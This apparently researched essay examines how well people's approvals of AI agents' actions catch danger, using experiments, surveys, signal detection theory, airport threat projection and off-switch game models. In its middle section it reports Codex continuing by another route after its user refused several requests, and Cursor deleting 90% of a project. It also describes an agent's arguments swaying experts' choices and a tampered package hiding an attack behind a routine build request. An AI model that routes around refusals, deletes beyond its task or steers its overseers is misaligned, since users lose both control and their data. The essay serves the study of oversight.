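An approval in this experiment isn't always a mistake. Yan counted an action as unauthorised if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, even if it was harmless. A participant who liked the idea of travel insurance could reasonably approve the purchase, which then had the user's permission. Approving the deletion of an old work record is harder to defend, because nobody had mentioned the record and the deletion was permanent.

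The setting may also have made people more careful than they would be at home. The instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant and asked for careful answers, and participants had nothing else to do. But the money wasn't theirs and the private messages didn't exist, so neither approving nor refusing had consequences for them. It is hard to say whether the setting made them more or less careful overall.

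### Why people's own rules protected them least

Users can write rules in advance to try to reduce approval fatigue. They think about spending or privacy once, calmly, and the assistant then follows their answer all day. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules received fewer requests than the first group (10.9 on average instead of 18), but stopped the fewest unauthorised actions. About 40% were blocked in the end, compared with 60% when people decided on every action and 54% when the model sorted the actions first.

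The immediate reason is that 114 of the 140 rules the 35 participants wrote required the assistant to ask. Another 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "go ahead" rules. As a result, the assistant asked participants about 199 of the 245 unauthorised actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "go ahead" rules. So participants explicitly approved about nine in ten of the unauthorised actions that went through in this group.

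For most of the categories, "ask" was a sensible choice. A participant who banned all spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and one who allowed all spending would have paid for the lounge pass. Private information was different, because none of the day's tasks required the assistant to read any. A "never" rule would have stopped both unauthorised reads without blocking any task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that no task would need private information, and it is hard to commit to a flat ban on something that might turn out to be useful.

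Choosing "ask" postponed the decision to a moment when people were more lenient. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being told to. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a request for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but Yan didn't ask why. Still, when designers offer "ask me first" as the cautious middle option, it often ends in approval.

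This doesn't explain why the people who wrote rules approved more of the requests they received than the other groups did. Selection explains part of the difference, because anyone who chose "never" for private data received no request about it, so those who did receive one were already more open to the idea. But even if actions blocked by a "never" rule count as refusals and actions allowed by a "go ahead" rule count as approvals, this group let through 148 of 245 unauthorised actions, or 60%, compared with 40% for the first group. People who have just written rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but that is a guess.

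The groups were small, and Yan's estimate of the gap between the first and third groups, 20 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 32. The gap between the second and third groups was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them gives a similar result, but leaves only 16 people in that group.

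Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much an approval system protects them.

### Tired reviewers and requests that can't be understood

The experiments counted approvals but provide little evidence of why people gave them. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about their habits, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026 and then running a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. If people did this as reliably as they say, Anthropic's testers should have caught far more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two groups are different people, and it is easier to be careful on a real project, but some of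 the gap is probably due to respondents overestimating how careful they are.

Several participants described fatigue. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. The same person had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all began to look alike.

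Other people skipped the review for reasons unrelated to tiredness. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some code planned to test whether it worked without reading any of it. Others relied on a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach, and 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission there. That can be reasonable, since a mistake in a sandbox does less damage. Sending fewer requests would help people who are tired of them, but it wouldn't do much for the interviewee with the deadline.

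Salerno and colleagues apply this to systems that learn from a user's past answers. If somebody has clicked "allow" forty times because they were in a hurry, the system shouldn't treat those clicks as evidence that they want the forty-first action to run without a question, since the clicks reflect fatigue rather than a preference.

The practitioners were less sure what the requests meant than the survey results suggest. Of the 115 people who answered the general questions, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave. But almost half of the 18 interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described only a partial understanding or none. One had approved an action expecting one result, and the agent did something else. Even a well-judged refusal may not prevent harm if the agent finds another way to proceed. The same interviewee had once refused several requests from Codex,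 which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

Self-reports are most doubtful when people describe firm limits. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant it full administrator rights. Yan found that people approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier ruled out, so the survey answers look more like intentions than predictions. The survey may also over-represent people with strong views about permissions, because it recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media.

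Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where software users post bug reports. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not been shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work.

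In the study, failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, without asking the user. In 31, a request appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Some cases involved both.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue, since users can otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. That is plausible for many of the 80, but reports of deleted folders rarely include the owner's reason for turning the requests off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its deletion protection to let it clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

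The 31 uninformative requests are a separate problem. Suppose an agent asks to run "cargo build", the standard command for turning Rust source code into a working program. If the project uses a package that an attacker has tampered with, the build can also read the user's login keys and change their command line settings. The request looks the same either way, so even a well-rested expert who reads it carefully would have to inspect the package to find the attack. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products on the market consist of a raw command on a single line, the least informative form.

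Accidents involving unreadable requests may be underreported compared with those involving automatic approval, so the counts of 31 and 80 are not a reliable measure of their relative importance. People who switched off the safeguards know they did and can say so when they write up the accident, but someone who approved an opaque command may never connect it with the damage. Public reports also leave out the cases where a reviewer caught a problem, so we can't use them to estimate how often review fails.

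### Expertise and plain language

Anthropic describes the people in its study as "paid professional testers" in the announcement and "paid developers" in a chart caption. Most should have been able to recognise at least some dangerous commands, yet 86% approved the one they saw, so expertise alone doesn't ensure a good answer. It might still help, but Anthropic doesn't break the results down by experience, so it's unclear whether the senior developers did any better than the beginners.

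Experts can also be swayed by an agent even when they pay close attention. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, a data set to analyse with an AI coding agent. At four points the analyst had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip had decided in advance which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time. Without its influence, they would have done so about half the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

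Both methods were acceptable, so none of those analysts made an error. Choosing a method is also a different task from spotting a dangerous command. But the result matters for approval requests because an agent that asks for permission usually gives reasons for the action. An expert who hears only the agent's reasons may approve the action because of them and sincerely believe the judgement was their own.

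Yan's participants had no technical background, and in the first two groups they refused more than half of the unauthorised actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Plain language may well have helped, since an ordinary person can form a view on "read your private messages" straight away but would have to decode a command first. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that it did.

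The two studies measured different failures. Anthropic's testers had to recognise that a command was dangerous, while Yan's participants had to notice that an action went beyond what the user had asked for, and could then decide they liked it anyway. People's refusal rate on one task, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on the other.

Bad requests were also much more common in Yan's study. In the first group, 7 of the 18 requests were unauthorised, and in the second, 7 of 10, so participants soon had a reason to refuse one and then to keep checking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless requests. Since people respond less to alarms they expect to be false, Yan's participants would probably have been more alert whatever the wording.

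Yan's participants also had nothing to do but decide what to allow, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do and each request interrupted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver of an agent's actions has to keep in mind: the agent's goal, its plan over many steps, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. A scripted day of 18 one-line actions gives the approver much less to keep track of than a long programming session does.

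Yan's seven actions were all things an adult can judge from everyday experience. Most people know what it means for somebody to read their bank transactions or announce that they are away from home. Few shop owners have similar experience with certificate verification, so Yan's results don't show that the owner of the broken checkout would do as well if the agent only replaced the technical terms with simpler ones.

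To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to show similar people the same actions, randomly present each action as a command or a sentence, and keep the share of harmful requests the same. Yan proposes similar experiments that would vary the wording and timing of requests and ask people why they approved them.

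## Measuring how much an answer says about the risk

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and almost any quality of review could produce that figure. If 1% of the requests are dangerous, users could reach 97% by refusing every dangerous request and approving about 98% of the harmless ones, or by approving every dangerous request and about 97% of the harmless ones. The overall rate therefore gives the approval rate for harmless requests to within about one percentage point, but the approval rate for dangerous ones could be anything from 0 to 100%.

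Collecting more approvals wouldn't narrow that range. To find the unsafe approval rate, a designer has to show people requests already known to be dangerous.

### Seeded requests and their harmless twins

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad items into the stream of requests that reviewers answer and measuring how many they catch. These are the seeded test requests that Anthropic used. A full test needs harmless requests as well, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every danger. It could go like this:

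1. Write a set of dangerous requests in the format the agent normally uses, and have several people who know the system confirm independently that each one is dangerous.
2. Write a harmless twin for each, with the same tool and about the same amount of text. If the dangerous request deletes the only copy of a shop's orders, its twin could delete a folder of temporary files.
3. Insert both kinds at random points in ordinary work, and make sure that no answer to them can run anything. Afterwards, show the reviewer the real request that the test displaced.
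4. Calculate the share of each kind that people approve, and from those two rates the likelihood ratios of a yes and of a no.
5. Keep separate results for different kinds of danger, and for requests early and late in a session.

Without the twins, a high ratio may only mean that people are wary of certain kinds of action. Yan's experiment had some good pairs. For example, the assistant needed to delete a duplicate itinerary but not the old work timesheet. However, the necessary actions also included searching the inbox and adding a trip to the calendar, which hardly anyone would refuse, and none of them involved reading private information. Some of the gap between the two approval rates may therefore reflect the kind of action rather than whether the user had asked for it.

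A designer can also use real past requests, but then nobody knows the right answers in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having assessors judge those cases with ample time and resources, then comparing their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

Few tests of this kind have been published. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a hidden back door in a code change, that both their automated monitors and their staff miss. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

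### The ratios from two experiments

A refusal has a likelihood ratio too. To keep the number above 1 for a useful reviewer, it is easiest to define it the other way up, as how many times more probable a no is when the action is unsafe than when it is safe:

likelihood ratio of a no = (1 − unsafe approval rate) ÷ (1 − legitimate approval rate)

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they would have approved 97% of ordinary requests, as Claude Code's users do, then a yes is about 1.12 times as likely for an ordinary request as for a dangerous one (0.97 ÷ 0.864), and a no is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous request as for an ordinary one (0.136 ÷ 0.03).

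Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests, or 1%, are dangerous. Reviewers with these rates approve about 86 of the dangerous requests and 9,603 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 9,689 approved requests, 0.89% are dangerous, so an approval lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.89%. Reviewers refuse the other 14 dangerous requests along with 297 harmless ones, so a refusal raises the risk to about 4.4%. A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval, but more than 95% of refusals still concern harmless requests.

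These figures combine two groups, paid testers and customers doing their own work. If the testers were fussier and refused 10% of harmless requests, the ratio would be 1.04 for a yes and only 1.4 for a no. If they refused 13.6% of harmless requests, their answers would carry no information. The chance error from testing 1,053 people is smaller, and would move the ratio for a yes only between about 1.10 and 1.15.

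Yan's first group, which decided on every action, is better for this purpose because the same people answered both kinds of request. They approved 94.1% of necessary actions and 40.3% of unauthorised ones.

| | Anthropic's testers, with the 97% from users | Yan's first group |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a no | 4.5 | 10 |
| A 1% risk after a yes | 0.89% | 0.43% |
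| A 1% risk after a no | 4.4% | 9.3% |

The last two rows for Yan's group are hypothetical because they assume that 1% of actions are unauthorised. In the experiment, 7 of the 18 actions (39%) were. At that rate, 21% of the actions people approved were unauthorised, as were 87% of those they refused. The same reviewers can therefore leave very different levels of remaining risk, depending on how often the agent misbehaves.

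A ratio averaged over many kinds of request can also hide large differences between them. A yes would have a ratio of about 4.6 for the unrequested public post about travelling, which 21% of the group approved, but only 1.07 for the phone call to the airport, which 88% approved.

### How many bits an answer carries

The two ratios describe a yes and a no separately. *Mutual information* combines them in one number, the average amount by which hearing the answer reduces uncertainty about whether the action is safe. The unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. The formula is

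mutual information = sum of p(risk, answer) × log₂ [ p(risk, answer) ÷ (p(risk) × p(answer)) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of safe or dangerous with yes or no, and p stands for probability. If the answer doesn't depend on the risk, the fraction in brackets is 1 for every combination, its logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

With Anthropic's rates and a 1% risk, the four terms are:

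- dangerous and approved, −0.0014
- dangerous and refused, +0.0029
- safe and approved, +0.0015
- safe and refused, −0.0015

They add up to about 0.0015 bits. Before anyone answers, the uncertainty about an action with a 1% risk is 0.081 bits, so the answer removes a little under 2% of it. Yan's rates would give 0.015 bits, or about 18% of that uncertainty.

Mutual information is useful for comparing two reviewers, or two designs of the same screen, on the same mix of requests, but it is a poor measure of whether to ask a reviewer at all. It treats all errors alike, although approving a wiped database does far more harm than refusing a harmless edit. It also depends on the assumed share of dangerous requests. When 1% are dangerous, even a perfect reviewer supplies only 0.081 bits per request, because there is little uncertainty to remove.

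### Ability and bias

People can let dangerous requests through because they can't distinguish them from harmless ones, or because they need a lot of convincing before they refuse anything. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport screeners. For approval requests, a *hit* would be refusing a dangerous request and a *false alarm* refusing a harmless one.

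The theory supposes that each request gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, that dangerous requests produce more suspicion on average, and that the reviewer refuses once suspicion passes a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of request apart. The reviewer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards refusing if it is negative.

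For Anthropic's testers, the hit rate is 13.6%, and the false alarm rate is again the 3% refusal rate borrowed from the users. The z values are −1.10 and −1.88. On these figures, the testers had some ability to spot danger (d′ = 0.78) and a strong lean towards yes (c = 1.49). For Yan's first group, d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.66.

If the testers had only been more suspicious, they would have refused more harmless commands along with the dangerous ones. With a d′ of 0.78 and no bias toward approving or refusing, they would have refused 65% of the dangerous commands and 35% of the harmless ones. Few people would keep using an agent for long if they had to refuse that many harmless commands. Only a higher d′ lets people catch more dangerous commands without refusing more harmless ones.

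However, signal detection theory doesn't distinguish inattentive reviewers from inexpert ones. d′ is near 0 both for an engineer who never looks at the requests and for a shop owner who looks but can't judge them. Because d′ is calculated across all requests, a reviewer who judged one in seven perfectly and approved the rest unread would look like someone of middling ability who always pays attention.

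If a reviewer approves every harmless request or catches every dangerous one, the corresponding rate is 0 or 1 and its z is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 1 ÷ (2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1 ÷ (2N), where N is the number of requests used to calculate the rate. With 20 harmless requests and no refusals, the false alarm rate becomes 2.5%.

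### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have mixed tests into real screening work for decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a system that also shows a message when a screener misses a projected threat.

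The best evidence that such tests measure something real comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners who caught more of the projected images were more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

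Buser and colleagues also worked out how many tests it takes to score one person. They used *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy. That is enough for a rough division into stronger and weaker groups, but psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9, if a score will have consequences for the person. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

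new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Starting from 0.7 at 100 tests, it takes about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

Screeners see enough bags to be scored individually, but most users of agents don't answer enough requests. If 3% of requests were tests, someone answering 30 requests a day would need more than 100 working days to see 100 tests. The number of tests needed would differ for approval requests, since it depends on how much people vary and how hard the tests are, but a designer will usually have to rely on the average for a group of similar people. The shop owner, who might answer a handful of technical requests a year, can never be scored individually.

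The kind of airport system that Buser and colleagues studied has a weakness worth avoiding in other designs. It records only hits and misses, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score, although colleagues would soon complain because each false alarm means a further search. Systems that insert complete images of bags, some with threats and some without, can also measure false alarms.

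Test requests can also be recognizable as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. The equivalent for an agent would be a request to wipe the whole drive in the middle of a spelling correction. People who catch only absurd requests may approve a plausible harmful one.

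Organisations that test themselves may also get flattering results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that American airports had submitted incomplete projection data every year from 2009 to 2014. The agency that runs the checkpoints had concluded that one of its two covert testing programmes was unreliable and had probably inflated pass rates. It later hired a contractor to provide independent validation of the tests.

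### Rare dangers and the effect of testing

People miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

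Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's criterion shifted strongly towards "nothing there", while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. They could still tell targets from other objects about as well, but they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average, though the direction of the shift is consistent.

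All of these are visual searches, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for someone reading approval requests. If the effect applies there too, a test in which a third of the requests are dangerous will overstate how well people do in ordinary use, where dangerous requests may be one in a thousand. Yan's figures probably overstate performance for this reason.

It also means that seeding changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays, and mixed in extra displays containing the letter. This led the students to find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. In one experiment with two possible targets, detection of the letter that most of the extra displays contained rose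 from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

A user who regularly sees seeded requests to delete data may become better at noticing deletions without becoming much better at noticing data leaks. The measured rate also applies only while the testing continues. If a designer tests for a month, gets a good result and then stops, the reviewers will no longer be as alert as they were when the rate was measured.

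Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening scans twice.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been no target. Becker and colleagues, however, recommend immediate feedback on the inserted tests, particularly missed ones, because it makes people aware that a target was there. For an agent, this suggests telling users about the dangerous requests they missed, but not congratulating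 them on each harmless one they approved.

### Small samples and disputed dangers

Even a sizeable effort at testing can leave the ratio very uncertain. Suppose a company shows one engineer 20 dangerous requests and 20 harmless twins, and the engineer approves 8 of the dangerous ones and 19 of the harmless ones. The ratio of a yes is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

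standard error = √(1/19 − 1/20 + 1/8 − 1/20) = 0.28

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a range from 1.4 to 4.1. The engineer's yes is probably informative, but it isn't clear how informative. For a no, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. Its range is wide, from about 1.7 to 84, because the estimate rests on a single refusal of a harmless request.

A sample of naturally occurring cases can contain too few dangers to measure detection reliably. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of grading agents' work when 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 defective items gives a steadier estimate. Since defects are then far more common in the sample than in real work, the results need reweighting before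 they can predict an overall approval rate. The likelihood ratio doesn't need this correction, because it compares the rate of a given answer among defective items with its rate among sound ones.

People can disagree about which of an agent's actions are dangerous, whereas a projected gun is clearly a gun. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that calling an action risky is a subjective judgement that depends on context and on how much risk someone will tolerate. For example, most participants evidently didn't object to Yan's phone call to the airport. If the call no longer counts as unauthorised, the ratio of a yes rises from 2.3 to 2.9, even though nobody's answers have changed. When the people writing the tests disagree about a case, it is safest to leave it out of the main calculation and report it separately.

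### Judging a single answer

All these measures need many requests, but a few partial checks can help an agent judge a single yes before acting on it.

The most useful test is to imagine that the risk were different and consider whether the answer would change. The agent can do part of this before it asks anyone, by writing the request as it would look if the action were dangerous. The shop owner's certificate question would read the same, so the answer can't depend on the danger unless the owner has other evidence, such as a notice from the payment company. When the two texts differ, the designer can show each version to a different group and compare the answers. Asking one person both versions is less informative, because seeing the second reveals what is being tested.

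This check can prove only that a request is useless. Even when two texts are visibly different, somebody who doesn't read them or doesn't understand the difference may say yes to both.

A designer can also check whether the answer changes what the agent does. Jarmak distinguishes a review that merely records a rejection from one connected to a point in the system that can stop the action. If the agent proceeds after a refusal, or reaches the same result by another route, the question had no effect, however well the person answered it. The designer has to check what happens after both a yes and a no, since a yes normally leaves the agent's plan unchanged. This check shows only whether the person has control, so a careless person with a working stop button would pass.

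The agent could also ask the person what could happen if the action goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests similar prompts at high-stakes moments, such as asking what assumption an approval rests on. The agent learns more from a wrong answer than from a right one. An owner who answers "nothing, it just fixes the payments" has not understood the request, so the agent shouldn't take the yes as a judgement about safety. But an owner who repeats "the certificate check will be off" may only be copying the screen. People can also understand a consequence and still accept it too readily. Everybody in Yan's study presumably knew what reading private messages meant, yet 35% of the first group allowed it.

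Response time is the easiest measure to record. An answer that arrives within half a second of a long, unfamiliar request almost certainly came from someone who hadn't read it. But a quick answer can be good if the command is familiar, and a slow one proves very little, since the person may have been doing something else. Patterns over time are more informative than single answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, and for times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. It also suggests recording whether people ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

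Each of these is easier to fake than a correct answer to a seeded request. If people know the system discounts quick answers, they can wait three seconds before clicking yes.

### Consent and side effects

Seeding means briefly deceiving people and recording how they react. The screeners in the European study knew that the airport used projected threats to monitor their performance. It seems fair to tell people at least that tests occur, though not when. If the tests continue, this should not distort the measurement much, because people will also be expecting tests when real dangers arrive.

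Test results can affect a reviewer's job. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers can reuse the data for performance evaluation, and that a measure can stop being a good measure once people aim for it. It proposes using missed tests to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. With fewer than about 100 tests per person, a penalty would often fall on someone who was merely unlucky.

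Tests also use up the attention they measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every additional request draws on, even one about a routine action. This includes both the test request and the harmless request paired with it. Adding three tests to every hundred requests is a modest burden for a paid reviewer. It is harder to justify for a shop owner who only wants the checkout repaired, and a fake request to delete the shop's orders could cause alarm. It is better to test paid volunteers with similar experience instead of people like the shop owner.

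Seeding can even create a new danger, because a user who has learned that alarming requests are often fake may start approving them to end the test sooner. An airport screener has less reason to do this, since one who suspects that a gun is only a projection loses nothing by pressing the button anyway. A designer can reduce the risk by making a missed test interrupt the work for longer than a correct refusal does, and can check for it by measuring whether people approve more of the later tests after seeing several.

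## Deciding whether to ask

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how informative an answer would be about the risk, which the likelihood ratio measures, as well as on what is at stake and what the agent would do without an answer. The *value of information* combines all of these. It is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now, and it is zero if no answer would change the decision.

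Much of the theory comes from a simple model of a robot that can let a person switch it off. An approval request has the same structure.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that has an action in mind but is unsure how much the person it works for would value it. Call that value U. It is positive if the action would help the person and negative if it would do harm. The robot has three moves:

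- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

For a coding agent, these correspond to running a command without asking, sending an approval request and dropping the command.

A robot that decides alone can only compare the average value of acting, E[U], with the 0 it gets from stopping, so the most it can expect is the larger of the two.

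Now suppose the person knows U and is perfectly rational, so they approve the action when it would help and stop it when it would do harm. Asking them then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever U is, this is at least as good as acting or stopping without asking, so it is also at least as good on average. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, asking is strictly better than deciding alone, because the person will sometimes prevent a mistake.

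At the other extreme is a person who says yes with some fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth. Waiting then yields

p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0

This is a weighted average of what the robot would get from acting and from stopping, so it can at most equal the better of the two. That happens, for example, when the person always says yes and acting is the better choice.

The shop owner with the broken checkout is close to the case where p is 1, so asking "Disable certificate verification?" has the same expected result as disabling it without asking. The question is unnecessary if disabling verification is a good idea on balance, and it won't prevent the change if it's a bad one. Overman and Bayati (2025) include this case in *The Oversight Game*, in a version of the game with many rounds. When the agent asks and the person trusts it, the proposed action runs exactly as if the agent had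 never asked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result for rational people to a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The theorem holds because a decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help. But a robot that waits for a person's answer has to abide by it, so asking an unreliable person can leave the robot worse off than deciding alone.

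### People who make mistakes

Most reviewers fall somewhere between these two extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* person, who approves an action with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how prone the person is to error. If the action is worth β, the person approves it 73% of the time. If it would do harm worth 3β, they approve it only about 5% of the time, so most mistakes concern actions that matter little. As β grows, the answers become more like coin flips.

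If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. Its average, E[π′], measures how closely the answers follow that value. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of well-judged answers, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. When the answers don't respond to the action's value, the first term is zero and waiting can't help.

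Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They argue that the car shouldn't offer its passenger a way to shut it down, because the car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows more generally that if the agent is certain of the values and the person makes random errors, deferring to the person is never optimal. Whether a confident agent may override a person's refusal is a separate question.

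A reviewer who can recognise danger can be useful without being good at the agent's job. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava. The overseer knew nothing about the agent's destination and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent asked for help near the lava and crossed without touching it. Both the agent and the overseer were computer programs, so the simulation is weak evidence of how people behave.

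The noisily rational model of people is too optimistic for approval requests. In this model, errors become rarer as the stakes rise, so people would almost never approve a disaster, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The model's approval rate also approaches half as people become more careless, whereas tired reviewers of agents seem to drift towards approving everything. It is safer to use error rates measured on real people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) makes this possible by deriving the expected value of each move for any beliefs about the action and any pair of error rates.

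### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth. But an agent that has just read ten thousand lines of code often knows more than its user about the likely consequences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that the agent and the person each see only part of the situation.

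Two theorems cover the extremes. If the agent knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, some optimal policy has the agent always wait for the person. If the person knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, some optimal policy has the agent never wait, even if the person is perfectly rational, because they have nothing to add. Other policies in which the agent does wait may be equally good, since waiting carries no penalty in this game.

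Between the extremes, each side knows something useful. In an example by Garber and colleagues, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent doesn't. The agent has obtained some code for the job and knows whether it is "legacy" code written for version 1.0 or "modern" code written for version 2.0, which the person doesn't know. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

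| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the agent always asks, the person can't infer from the question which kind of code the agent has. A person with version 1.0 has an even chance of +3 or −5 if the code runs, which averages −1, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 has an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so they approve. The average payoff across the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

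The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1. For modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and approves on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, the best possible result in this game. If the agent never asked, it could average at most 1/2.

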